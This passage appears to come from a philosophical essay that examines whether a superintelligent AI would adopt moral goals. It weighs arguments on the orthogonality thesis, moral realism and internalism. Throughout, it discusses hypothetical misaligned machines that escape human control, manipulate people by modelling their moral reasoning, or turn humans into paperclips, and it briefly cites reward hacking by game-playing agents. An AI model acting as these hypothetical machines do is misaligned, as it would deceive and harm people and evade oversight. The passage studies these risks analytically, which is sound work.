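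Häggström deals in the same way with the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. He reads "better" as "better for the machine's goal" and concludes that the thought is false. The machine then seems to have found a mistake about promises, but it has only answered a question about Go. To show that the thought is mistaken, Häggström would need to add that keeping promises could not be better by any other standard. That is close to the only-goals claim, on which nothing counts for or against an agent's actions except through the agent's own goals. Häggström is therefore defending the orthogonality thesis with a claim similar to the normative one that Müller and Cannon read into it and attack.

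Häggström sees that readers may accuse him of assuming subjectivism, and his response to them is a better argument. If "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments, or less pleasure and more suffering in the world, AlphaGo+++ could easily work out that killing everyone has negative utility. But it might respond that it cares about winning at Go and not about the Ten Commandments. This version only predicts what would motivate the machine, so it doesn't require that the killing be acceptable by any standard other than the machine's own.

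Häggström also suggests that humans change their goals partly because they are confused about what they want, whereas the machine knows what it wants and sticks to it. He says the closest human approximations include a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. Müller and Cannon, by contrast, treat reflecting on goals as a defining feature of general intelligence. This kind of resolve is hard to admire in the addict, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on whether keeping one's goals is wise. It would be true even if every paperclip maximiser were foolish to keep its goal, provided the machine was good enough at making paperclips.

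### The circle in Häggström's reply

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal by some more fundamental measure, and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal was never to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until it came across a worthier goal.

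Häggström later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable final goal of maximising paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending. If there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on, no superintelligence could keep such a goal for long. He is sceptical that such truths exist but doesn't think he can rule them out.

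Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, had already criticised the same pattern of reasoning as "the finality argument". In one version of the argument, only a higher-ranking goal could warrant changing a final goal, and since no such goal exists, a rational agent will never change its final goal. Totschnig objects that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal has authority only if it serves some value, and is otherwise "irrelevant and moot". The AI therefore wouldn't pursue just any goal its makers gave it.

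The finality argument is open to this objection because it uses the word "warranted", and what would warrant a change is a different question from what would cause one. But the objection itself relies on a move from one question to the other. A goal can have no authority and still control what an agent does, just as a smoker who sees nothing good in smoking can still light a cigarette. If we reserve the word "goal" for things that have authority, Clippy may not have a goal, and we would need another word for what its plans aim at. Knowing that this aim lacked authority would change Clippy's behaviour only if something in Clippy responded to authority.

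Totschnig has another argument, which doesn't rely on authority. A machine has to understand its goal in terms of its picture of the world, and that picture may change as it learns. Someone told today to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to reinterpret the instruction or give up on it. A superintelligence might likewise discover that the terms in which people defined its goal don't fit the world. This is a good reason to doubt that we can predict what such a machine will do. But the machine would be reinterpreting or abandoning its goal because the goal's description didn't fit the world, and this could happen to a kind goal as easily as to a cruel one.

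### Where reflection might lead

Even if superintelligent machines revised their goals after reflecting on them, people would be safer only if the new goals were good for people. In the online discussion, Müller and Cannon suggested that they were assuming only that the results of reflection wouldn't be random. A reader replied that reflection could be non-random and still lead machines to conclude that humans were evil for having enslaved them.

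True moral conclusions might not be safe for us either. Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it. They add that people who warn about existential risk don't regretfully hold this view. Häggström replies that Bostrom came very close to doing so in his 2014 book. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to convert matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the most efficient arrangement. Bostrom's proposed compromise was to convert almost the whole accessible universe and leave a small preserve for humans, such as the Milky Way.

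Häggström pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the path could end at most of those points. If morality compelled every sufficiently intelligent agent, all paths would lead to the same point. He also considers that there might be several stopping points, but far fewer than the thesis suggests. For example, one of Müller and Cannon's readers thought that egoism and altruism might both survive any amount of reflection. If there were several stopping points, AI developers would have to work out which were good and start the machine close enough to one of them.

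### Both arguments with one sense of "reason"

The critics' case can be stated entirely in terms of normative reasons.

1. There is a decisive normative reason for any agent that can understand it not to kill everyone to win at Go.
2. A machine with general intelligence would recognise this reason.
3. A generally intelligent agent never does what it recognises a decisive normative reason not to do.
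4. So no machine with general intelligence would kill everyone to win at Go.

The argument is valid, and many people would accept the first premise. Müller and Cannon give some support to the second by pointing to human moral reflection, at least if moral reasoning is a skill that a superintelligence would have. The third premise is false of humans, who sometimes do things they are sure they have decisive reason not to do. Replacing "never" with "rarely" would make it more plausible, but the conclusion would then be about what is likely, which is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Without some version of the third premise, the machine's ability to see that its goal is bad implies nothing about how it will act.

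Häggström's case can be stated entirely in terms of motivating reasons.

1. Only considerations about how to win more games of Go ever move the machine.
2. The fact that another goal would be morally better is not normally a consideration of that kind.
3. So the fact that another goal would be morally better will not normally move the machine to adopt it.

This argument is also valid, and it contains no claim about what the machine ought to do. Someone who thinks that killing everyone for the sake of Go would be monstrous can accept all of it. If we replace the claims about what moves the machine with claims about its normative reasons, the first premise becomes an application of the only-goals claim, and the conclusion becomes that the machine has no normative reason to adopt a morally better goal. We could not infer from that conclusion what the machine will do.

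Therefore, only Häggström's inference holds, from what moves the machine to what it will keep pursuing. It holds only as a conditional, because its first premise describes a kind of machine whose possibility is in dispute. Häggström admits that this makes his argument circular. To avoid this circularity, a defender needs an independent reason to believe that such a machine could have general intelligence.

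Suppose Armstrong's oracle can answer questions about anything, including which of the fourteen thoughts are true, and a much simpler program asks it only which action would lead to the most wins at Go. The whole system can answer moral questions better than any human, but its moral answers never affect what it does. Müller and Cannon could say that the system lacks general intelligence because the part that chooses its actions never reflects on its goal. But the system would be as good as any other at predicting what people will do to stop it, so it could still escape their control.

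## Would a superintelligence that knew moral truths act on them?

If Armstrong's oracle answers moral questions correctly, a machine that consults it only about Go has access to correct moral answers but never uses them. Some philosophers would deny that such a machine knows any moral truths, because they think that anyone who really judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it. If they are right, and a superintelligence would know moral truths, there seems to be a short proof that it would be moral.

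### Häggström's three conditions

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats moral realism as one of four challenges to the view of AI goals that he defends. His later reply to Müller and Cannon spells out what this challenge requires. Häggström gives three conditions:

1. *Realism*: there is an objectively true morality.
2. *Cognitivism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
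3. *Internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act in accordance with it.

The last two labels usually stand for weaker claims. Cognitivism is normally the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false, and it doesn't imply that anyone can find out which are true. Motivational internalism is normally the view that someone who makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it, though other motives might be stronger.

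Häggström calls the combination he needs the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, he says, we live in a beautifully benign world, whose laws allow matter to become intelligent and guarantee that sufficiently intelligent matter will work for the good.

The argument is valid only if "can learn" is changed to "will learn". A paperclip maximiser might be able to work out what morality requires but never spend the time on it, just as most people could learn Finnish but don't. With that change, the three conditions imply that a sufficiently intelligent machine would act morally.

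Häggström thinks we should give a probability somewhere between zero and one to all three conditions being true. Suppose someone who had ignored the conditions put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent, then decided there was a one in four chance that all three were true. Even if meeting all three would remove the risk completely, the estimate should fall only to 7.5 per cent.

### Counting philosophers

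Dung discusses a version of this argument and notes that its premises are fairly popular. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 65.35 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 25.88 per cent favoured anti-realism. On moral motivation, 41.18 per cent favoured internalism and 44.80 per cent favoured externalism.

We can't tell from these figures how many metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap could be anything from about 7 to 41 per cent. It would be about 27 per cent if the two opinions were statistically independent, but Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to be externalists. PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations*, which covers 931 philosophers in the 2009 survey, gives a weak correlation of 0.194 between moral realism and externalism. This is for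 philosophers in general, not metaethicists, but it suggests that the overlap is below 27 per cent.

Someone who thinks a moral judgment is a kind of desire can easily explain why it motivates, but has trouble explaining how it could be objectively true. A realist who thinks a moral judgment is a belief about an objective fact has trouble explaining why it motivates, especially if she also accepts the Humean theory that beliefs alone never motivate anyone.

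Philosophers are also closely divided about moral motivation, and opinion has shifted a little. Of the 1,429 philosophers of all specialisms who answered the question in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 41.01 per cent favoured internalism and 39.33 per cent externalism. In the survey's comparison with 2009, externalism overtook internalism, rising from 29.75 to 33.18 per cent while internalism fell from 34.91 to 29.63 per cent.

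Even a large overlap would be poor evidence for Häggström's third condition. The survey asked about "internalism" without specifying how strong the motivation had to be or what sort of mind had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that moral judgments typically motivate people to some degree, and a philosopher might call herself an internalist because she thinks this is no accident. She could still believe that people often give in to temptation, and she may never have considered whether moral judgments would motivate a machine.

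### "Has a reason or is motivated"

Dung defines a strong version of internalism as the view that, necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something "has a reason or is motivated" to do it. Having a reason here may mean having a normative reason, which is different from being motivated. Dung then concentrates on motivation, but the argument is worth considering for normative reasons too.

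Here is the version with "has a reason".

1. A superintelligence would know the moral truths, so it would judge that it ought not to take people apart for their atoms.
2. Anyone who judges that she ought not to do something has a normative reason not to do it.
3. So a superintelligence would have a normative reason not to take people apart.

This argument is valid, and many people would accept its conclusion, but we can't use it to predict what the machine will do unless we also assume that the machine responds to its normative reasons.

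The machine's moral knowledge also adds very little in this version. If the harm to people is a reason not to take them apart, it is presumably a reason for an ignorant machine too, just as the petrol in the glass was a reason for the thirsty man not to drink it. And the second step looks false when the judgment is mistaken. An inquisitor may sincerely judge that he ought to burn heretics, but few of us would say that his judgment gives him a reason to burn them. We could restrict the step to true judgments, but then the moral truth seems to provide the reason, whether or not anyone makes the judgment.

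Replacing "has a normative reason" with "is motivated" changes the conclusion to the claim that a superintelligence would have at least some motive not to take people apart. This claim is about what drives the machine, but the motive might be so weak that the prospect of more paperclips easily outweighs it. Häggström's third condition avoids this problem only because it includes the claim that the agent will actually act.

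Taken literally, the "or" in the definition means that an agent with a reason but no motive satisfies it. So someone who accepts the definition because it seems obvious that moral judgments come with reasons hasn't agreed that they come with motives.

### The amoralist

The standard objection to internalism is the possibility of amoralists. Dung imagines amoralists who write excellent ethics papers and give others good moral advice, but feel no motivation to do what they say they ought to. An externalist can accept that such people sincerely believe their own moral claims.

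A strong internalist can accept that a professor of moral philosophy could be indifferent to morality, but say that when he calls lying wrong, he isn't sincerely judging that it is wrong. Perhaps he uses "wrong" in what R. M. Hare called an "inverted commas" sense, to mean roughly "what other people call wrong". Or he may not be fully competent with moral words, even though he uses them in the right places.

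Dung applies this to a superintelligence that announces that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everybody into paperclips. Strong internalism is compatible with this scenario, but implies that the machine wasn't making a genuine moral judgment, which Dung says "is not comforting".

The reply works because it treats internalism as a condition on what counts as a moral judgment, not as a theory of how moral learning changes a mind. Similarly, it is necessarily true that nobody who regularly eats steak is a vegetarian, but it doesn't follow that a man who learns everything about vegetarianism will stop eating steak.

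If knowing a moral truth requires judging it to be true, and making that judgment requires motivation, then a superintelligence with no moral motivation doesn't know any moral truths. Dung must therefore reject the premise that a superintelligence would know them, at least in the internalist's sense of "know". A critic could object that a superintelligence is supposed to surpass us in every kind of understanding, but this one would lack an understanding that ordinary people have.

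The critic then needs to say what the machine would be unable to do. It can tell us which acts are wrong, explain why, and find the flaw in a bad argument for lying. According to the internalist, it lacks the motive it would need for these to be sincere moral judgments. If it lacks only that motive, we can't infer anything about how well it can plan. If it also lacks some moral insight that only a motivated mind can have, the critic would have to show that a paperclip maximiser couldn't achieve its goal without that insight.

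Dung also relies on the familiar argument that a machine usually has no instrumental reason to change its final goal, but this would be less effective here. When used to predict what a machine will do, the argument assumes that only what serves the machine's present goals can motivate it. Strong internalists reject that assumption because they think a sincere moral judgment motivates whoever makes it, whatever their other goals.

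### Moved in so far as it is rational

Many internalists hold a more modest view, which Dung calls conditional internalism. They accept that there could be sincere amoralists but think something is wrong with them. On this view, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or is motivated to do it *if she meets condition C*, where C might be that she is psychologically normal or practically rational.

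Taking C to be psychological normality doesn't help much, because a superintelligence needn't be psychologically normal. Practical rationality is more promising. Michael Smith argues in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that someone who judges an act to be right is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Korsgaard similarly thinks that reasons must be able to motivate us insofar as we are rational. A depressed woman who sincerely judges that she ought to ring her mother, but can't summon any inclination to do it, isn't a counterexample to either view, because her depression interferes with her rationality.

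This suggests a better argument than the one from strong internalism.

1. There is a decisive normative reason, for any agent that can understand it, not to turn people into paperclips.
2. A superintelligence would recognise this reason.
3. In so far as an agent is rational, the reasons it recognises move it in proportion to their strength.
4. A superintelligence would be fully rational in this sense.
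5. So a superintelligence would not turn people into paperclips.

The argument uses "reason" in its normative sense throughout and explicitly connects reasons to motivation in the third step. The fact that people often act against their own judgment doesn't refute it, because someone who does so, such as a smoker who knows that she should quit but doesn't, is less than fully rational.

The argument now depends on its fourth step, the claim that a superintelligence would be rational. "Rational" here means, among other things, being moved to act by the reasons one recognises, so to make this claim is to assume what we were trying to find out. Bostrom could accept the first three steps and say that a machine with enormous skill at prediction and planning may not be rational in this way.

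A follower of Smith or Korsgaard might argue that any effective agent must be able to turn its conclusions about what to do into action. A paperclip maximiser that concluded it should buy steel and then didn't would be bad at making paperclips. So a superintelligence must have a general tendency to do what it concludes it has most reason to do, and there is no obvious reason why this tendency would exclude moral conclusions.

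This is the most attractive argument for the fourth step, and it fits a machine that plans as people often do, by asking what it has most reason to do and then doing it. Such a machine would need some special defect to ignore only its moral conclusions. But a machine can also plan by working out which action would produce the most paperclips and then taking it. This machine reliably acts on its conclusions about paperclips but has no tendency to act on conclusions about reasons. Unlike the smoker's weakness, which undermines her own plan, its indifference to morality doesn't interfere with any of its plans. Whether a superintelligence would be rational in Smith's sense therefore depends on how it makes decisions, and it could plan well without being rational in this sense.

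The same issue arises in *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a post that argues in six steps from moral realism to the conclusion that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. The fourth step is that believing something to be wrong is "a very good reason and motivator" for not doing it. A footnote gives two ways to support this. One is that an ideally rational agent that judges something to be wrong has a decisive reason not to adopt it as a final goal. The other is that such a belief gives a sufficiently rational agent some motivation, which other motives could outweigh.

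The post describes the claim about decisive reasons as the stronger of the two. It certainly says more about reasons, but it doesn't mention motives, so it supports a prediction only if we add that ideally rational agents do what they have decisive reason to do. The other claim is about motivation, but according to the footnote, it doesn't guarantee that even a perfectly rational and intelligent agent will be moral. Both claims apply only to agents that are rational enough, and the footnote also says that a strong externalist could reject the step altogether.

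### What if the truth had to move everyone?

Ordinary internalism connects a person's moral judgments with that person's own motives. According to Yudkowsky, modern philosophers who hold it seem to mean roughly that when I call an act right, part of what I am saying is that it motivates me. By itself, this is compatible with orthogonality. A saint and a fanatic could each be motivated by their own judgments, and a paperclip maximiser that never made moral judgments wouldn't be a counterexample to internalism.

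Yudkowsky's "universalist moral internalism" does conflict with the orthogonality thesis, because it holds that moral truths by themselves motivate every being that understands them. The table compares it with the other views.

| Version | Whom does morality move? | Must the motive win? |
|---|---|---|
| Häggström's condition | Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires | Yes |
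| Universalist internalism | Any being that understands what is right | Apparently, since a true moral argument has to compel everyone |
| Strong internalism | Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to act | No |
| Conditional internalism | Anyone who sincerely judges this and meets a further condition, such as being rational | No |

Yudkowsky lists six ways to deal with the conflict. One is to look for a hidden flaw in the reasoning about paperclip maximisers, and another is to argue that a paperclip maximiser's mind must be defective in a way that makes it less capable. These would be real objections to the orthogonality thesis, because they imply that people couldn't build certain machines, or that the machines would perform worse than expected.

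Someone could instead refuse to call the machine intelligent, even while it builds Dyson spheres, structures that surround stars to collect their energy. Or she could refuse to say that it truly understands what is right, even though it predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about the subject. Yudkowsky compares both moves to a man who insists that no Scotsman takes sugar in his porridge and, on meeting one who does, says he is no true Scotsman. Dung's internalist makes a similar move about sincere judgment. This move may be good philosophy of language, but it doesn't change what we expect the machine to do.

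The other two options give up something about morality. One is nihilism, the view that no moral argument is true, because a true one would have to compel everyone and none compels a paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky thinks this undermines itself, since the paperclip maximiser doesn't care whether the case for paperclips must compel everyone. This objection may not trouble a nihilist, who needn't expect the machine to care about anything except paperclips. But nihilism follows only if a moral truth has to move every mind, and it seems more reasonable to give up that requirement than to conclude that torture isn't wrong. Yudkowsky's remaining option is to give it up, at least as a claim about how actual minds behave. Moral realists can do this and remain realists, and many do, since they are externalists.

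### Would a much smarter agent probably see it?

It would be good news if moral knowledge motivated most of the minds people are likely to build, and a critic of orthogonality can argue for this without claiming that it would motivate every possible mind. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues for roughly this. Its example is an agent ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. If moral realism is true, the post argues, such an agent would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would start pursuing pleasure.

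The blogger thinks the question is what would happen to an actual agent as it became highly intelligent, not whether we can imagine a brilliant machine that only wants paperclips. We can also imagine a machine that reasons very well about everything except evolution, which it rejects. Nobody expects to meet one, because a good general reasoner would look at the evidence and change its mind.

The blogger puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 per cent and that of the orthogonality thesis near 50 per cent. If the thesis can fail only through the discovery of moral truths, these figures imply that, given realism, a superintelligence would have about a 59 per cent chance (0.5 ÷ 0.85) of both discovering the moral truths and acting on them. Anyone who is as confident in realism but doubts that moral beliefs have much influence on motives should choose a lower number.

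The post also makes a "realist's wager". The blogger thinks that if realism is false, there is about an even chance that nothing matters, in which case it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. That leaves a 7.5 per cent chance that realism is false and things matter anyway, and the post treats the other 92.5 per cent as the chance that realism is true. This can't be right as a forecast of what the machine will do, because the wager is about whether we have any reason to care what happens. If there are no moral truths, the machine is no more likely to discover any just because its victims' deaths wouldn't matter. The forecast should still use 85 per cent as the chance that realism is true.

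#### Replies to Bostrom

Bostrom suggests that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires. The blogger finds this unlikely because instrumental rationality is just a part of general rationality. On this view, we have no more reason to expect a machine that is rational only about means than one that is rational about everything except black holes. The blogger also argues that a machine capable of taking over the world would know calculus and know that no bachelor is married. Since it could discover such facts, which aren't part of the natural world, it should be able to discover moral facts too.

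This is a reasonable argument for the recognition step, at least for someone who already thinks that moral facts resemble mathematical ones. But a machine that makes mistakes in calculus will build bridges that fall down, so its developers or the machine itself will notice and correct the mistakes. It is much less clear what would correct a mistake about whether paperclips are worth having.

The argument is less informative about motivation. In the discussion of the post, the blogger compares morality with chess, arguing that anything good at reasoning in general will be good at chess unless someone deliberately prevents it. That seems true, but being good at chess is different from wanting to play. A superintelligence able to beat any grandmaster might still never start a game unless winning helped it achieve something else.

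Bostrom also suggests that an intelligent agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do. The blogger replies that we don't know how to program desires like that. We train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and not others, and we get whatever system develops. If we could install values directly, we could install good ones, and alignment would be much easier.

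A trained system may end up with strong desires, including ones that nobody chose, even though developers don't write a final goal into it. Nobody programmed a love of sugar into human beings, and plenty of us eat more of it than we think we should. The reply therefore shows that developers might struggle to build a paperclip maximiser on purpose, but it doesn't show that a trained system would have no desires that could outweigh its moral insights. The point about alignment concerns how easily we could make a machine good, not whether it would become good by itself.

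The blogger also argues that such desires could not survive. Someone with an overwhelming urge to make paperclips would realise that pleasure was more worth bringing about once she had experienced it. People have overcome evolved instincts in a similar way, such as the tendency to condemn things merely for being disgusting. These examples are encouraging, but people who overcome disgust usually already care about something else, such as treating others fairly or not being foolish. The examples show that reflection can change what a person does when she has other motives.

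The blogger replies to the Humean theory of motivation with Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The blogger says that a fully rational person wouldn't have this indifference, so a fully rational machine wouldn't prefer paperclips to happiness. Parfit's example supports, at most, the claim that the man's preference is irrational. He still has the preference, and nothing in the story suggests that a higher IQ would change it. To conclude that a superintelligence wouldn't be like him, we need the premise that it would be fully rational, which is the fourth step of the repaired argument.

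#### The missing premise

A commenter makes this objection using the example of psychopaths. If an AI discovers true norms but nobody has made it care about following them, it is like a psychopath who knows what is right and ignores it. The commenter concludes that the motivating power of moral norms "is a premise beyond them being objectively true". The blogger agrees, and says that a separate post defending moral realism argues for this premise.

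In the discussion, the blogger also says that recognising something as irrational can be motivating. This is easy to accept for humans, who tend to be like that. A mathematician who notices a contradiction in her work usually wants to remove it, and most people dislike finding out that they have been unreasonable. But a forecast about machines would need the stronger claim that recognising irrationality does motivate most highly intelligent minds, whatever else they want.

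The blogger replies that even real psychopaths care about their own suffering, and that reason may not obviously require us to care about anyone else's. A person would have to understand Parfit's difficult argument that the boundary between oneself and others is arbitrary to see that it does, and would then have to act on it. The blogger says that most humans suffer from weakness of will, but that fully rational AIs wouldn't.

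Another commenter doubts that the argument can get from self-interest to concern for others. The man who ignores future Tuesdays already cares about his own pain on other days, so he would get more of what he wants by caring about Tuesdays too. Someone who discovers that the boundary between people is arbitrary has no such incentive to care about others, and may have to give up things she wants if she does. The objection matters for safety because a machine that valued only its own pleasure might be no kinder to us than one that valued paperclips. The blogger accepts that a pleasure-seeking machine might turn the world into paperclips, but thinks this could be good overall if the machine enjoyed it enough.

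A machine that isn't conscious might never learn what is good about pleasure. The blogger answers that it would probably try to become conscious to find out, just as we would try an unfamiliar experience if many aliens told us it was good. But we would try it because we already like good experiences, whereas a paperclip maximiser would want to know whether becoming conscious would lead to more paperclips.

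#### Would it discover the right morality?

Several commenters also question whether a superintelligence would recognize moral truths. One compares moral assumptions with Euclid's postulates. Geometers took the parallel postulate for granted for centuries, until mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. An intelligent being with different moral starting points might likewise work out a consistent morality that we would find appalling. The blogger thinks we discover moral truths by reflecting on the nature of things like pleasure, much as we discover that married bachelors are impossible. If so, the starting points can themselves be discovered. But the comparison with bachelors doesn't help much, because preferring paperclips to pleasure doesn't appear to be a contradiction, unlike denying that bachelors are unmarried.

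Another commenter asks whether average humans are intelligent enough to see moral truths. If they are, it is puzzling that they disagree so much. If they aren't, it would be a remarkable coincidence if a superintelligence agreed with the blogger's values. It would also be a coincidence if humans were right at the threshold. A third participant suggests that this may not be a coincidence, because knowing the true morality could be such a disadvantage for survival that every species stops evolving just short of discovering it.

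A realist needn't accept these alternatives. Intelligence might make moral knowledge easier to acquire even if no level of intelligence guarantees agreement, and disagreement is compatible with steady progress. But the commenter is right that confidence in moral realism is different from confidence in one's own moral views. Someone discussing *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* points out that if our present moral beliefs are badly wrong, the correct ones could look almost arbitrary to us. A superintelligence that discovered and obeyed them might then alarm us as much as one that made paperclips.

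### From tendencies to "likely"

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* also argues from tendencies. It argues that more intelligent agents tend to have truer beliefs, including moral ones, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals, so superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. It opposes Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on final goals. The post acknowledges that this argument doesn't refute the weak form of Yudkowsky's thesis, that a paperclip-making agent is possible.

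One commenter objects that the premises give only the direction of an effect, so "likely" doesn't follow from them. Intelligence might slightly improve an agent's moral beliefs, and those beliefs might slightly affect its goals, while something else, such as its training, mattered far more. For example, in a linear model where intelligence affects goals only through moral beliefs, if intelligence has a correlation of 0.5 with true moral beliefs, and true moral beliefs have a correlation of 0.5 with good goals, then the correlation between intelligence and good goals is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Intelligence would then account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in how good agents' goals are. If intelligence also affected goals in other ways, the overall correlation could be larger, or it could be negative.

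The same commenter notes that the effect might be strong only at extreme levels of intelligence. A machine could be intelligent enough to overpower humanity long before it was intelligent enough to settle ethics. Even if every mind became moral in the limit, machines well short of that limit could still harm people.

Another commenter distinguishes three things that the argument conflates: believing that some objectively privileged system classifies an act as wrong, believing that the act is wrong, and not doing it. An internalist will say that believing an act is wrong already includes some motivation not to do it. But then intelligence alone may give a superintelligence only the belief about the system, which is the kind of belief an amoralist has.

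### Can a machine understand people without caring?

Someone could accept that intelligence is compatible with many goals and still argue that it isn't compatible with goals that harm people. People would try to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, so the machine would need to predict their behaviour. That behaviour depends partly on their moral views, so the machine would have to learn about morality. And if moral truths motivate everyone who understands them, learning about morality would make the machine give up its plan. On this argument, a superintelligence might still have almost any goal that didn't affect us, such as rearranging the dust on a distant moon.

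The argument depends on universalist internalism, but it would have a problem even if that were true. To predict people's behaviour, a machine needs to know what they believe about right and wrong and how they reason about it, but not whether they are correct. Similarly, someone who wants to predict when believers in astrology will put off signing contracts should learn what astrologers say about Mercury. They may become very good at applying astrologers' rules to new cases without coming to believe that Mercury influences contracts.

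A defender could reply that astrology is false, whereas moral truths might help explain people's moral views. Perhaps people condemned slavery because it was wrong, and a machine that missed this would be slower to predict that they would condemn it. But the machine could make the same prediction from what slavery did to people and how people respond when they learn about it. If its model of people were good enough, it could foresee which moral arguments would persuade them and plan accordingly, as a tobacco company might study the arguments that persuade smokers to quit.

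## Does learning to reason well bring moral motivation? Evidence from people and language models

A machine could learn how people reason about morality and use that knowledge only to manipulate them, though this may be rare in practice. If whatever makes a system good at reasoning usually makes it care about people too, an indifferent superintelligence would be possible but unlikely.

### Railton's shared root

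In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Peter Railton (2020) suggests a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethically relevant features, such as harm or unfairness. If so, a machine with high general intelligence would normally have both abilities, and nobody could easily remove its ethical sensitivity without damaging its problem-solving.

The idea comes from how children learn. An infant has to predict people as well as objects, and she predicts people better once she stops treating them as copies of herself and represents what they want and believe. She needs much the same knowledge to tell a cruel act from an accident. She also has to trust her senses and the people around her before she has evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise she would never collect any. Railton thinks that curiosity, this revisable trust and a general capacity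 to learn may be enough for a child to acquire both common sense and ethical competence. By age two, children will help a stranger finish a task without any reward. At three or four, they resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason.

Railton also polls his students about runaway trolleys. In one case, the only way to save five workers is to beckon to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. Between 60 and 70 per cent of the students say one shouldn't beckon. In another case, waving the five workers off the track will also lead a bystander to step onto it and be killed, and 70 to 90 per cent say one should wave. Most students would trust a roommate less for beckoning but not for waving. Railton infers that they judge an act partly by imagining what kind of person would do it, using the same mental models they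 use to predict people's behaviour. He calls these informal polls only suggestive.

If Railton is right, a machine that understands people well already has much of what it needs to make moral judgments. That supports the recognition step of the bridge premise, but Railton defines ethical sensitivity as the capacity to detect ethically relevant features *and* respond to them appropriately. The polls provide little evidence about whether a machine would respond appropriately. The helpful toddlers are better evidence of motivation, but Railton treats their cooperativeness as a disposition that makes learning possible, not as something they acquire by becoming good at prediction. A machine might need to start with a similar disposition.

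On empathy, Railton thinks an artificial system could simulate other people's states of mind without feeling anything, if it modelled them well and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals when choosing what to do. A paperclip maximiser would have a strong incentive to model people well, but it could do so without giving their goals intrinsic weight, which is what would protect them.

#### Psychopaths and Machiavellians

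Railton uses research on psychopathy as evidence that a lack of ethical sensitivity harms intelligence. The research he cites found that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves. These deficits help explain why psychopaths struggle to stick to long-term plans, and they contradict popular fiction's portrayal of psychopaths as brilliant and controlled.

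It isn't clear what causes what. Perhaps indifference to others hinders the development of intelligence, as the hypothesis requires. But poor attention and impulse control could also damage moral learning and problem-solving separately. In that case, a machine with excellent attention might solve problems well while remaining indifferent to people. Also, one of the studies Railton cites examined adolescent inpatients, who may have other difficulties that affect their test results.

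Railton accepts that some manipulative people, whom psychologists call Machiavellian, are intelligent and successful, but he replies that exploiting a community that shares knowledge is different from building one. In trust games, Machiavellians tend to play the strategy that economists call rational. This is not the predominant disposition in any known human society, and the societies that cooperate most effectively depart from it furthest. Similarly, self-driving cars would learn faster if they pooled their data than if each kept its own for strategic advantage.

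This is a good argument that isolated, selfish learners are at a disadvantage. But a paperclip maximiser could pool data with a million copies of itself that share its goal, and none of them would need to care about anyone else. Railton adds that superintelligent machines should be able to see that humans are worth more as partners than as "peons or fodder". That gives a machine an instrumental reason to cooperate as long as humans have something useful to contribute.

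Dung points out that Railton's view is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. But the view does conflict with the spirit of the thesis. If systems that become superintelligent acquire moral abilities by default, and those abilities include moral motivation, we have much less to fear from building one.

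### Rewards and skill

Dung supports his distinction between understanding morality and wanting to act on it by pointing to reinforcement learning. Designers choose the reward function, which scores what the system does, and the system doesn't revise it as it grows more skilled. Dung argues that a system can become excellent at earning more or less any reward, which would be an analogue of the orthogonality thesis in existing technology. For example, some programs that play video games learn to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles, and their skill at getting points doesn't lead them to stop.

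The example shows that a program can use skill at a task to pursue a pointless score. It doesn't test Railton's hypothesis, though, because a program that only plays a video game lacks general intelligence and has never had to understand anyone.

Dung also assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal. He uses "goal" in a thin sense, where saying that a system has a goal describes a pattern in its behaviour. In that sense, the circling program's goal is plausibly to score points. But training can give a more complex system desires that nobody chose, so even if developers can use almost any reward, they may not be able to give it almost any goal.

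Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of rewards could produce the broad, real-world abilities of a superintelligence. He notes that rewards can't be too sparse. For example, a program rewarded only for completing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things, would have almost nothing to learn from, because a beginner acting at random will almost never complete it. Rewarding the program for exploring and finding materials is more likely to produce a good player. In that case, some rewards are more likely than others to produce intelligence, at least with this training method. This limits how freely skills and goals can be paired, but the rewards it favours are for exploration and resources, not for kindness.

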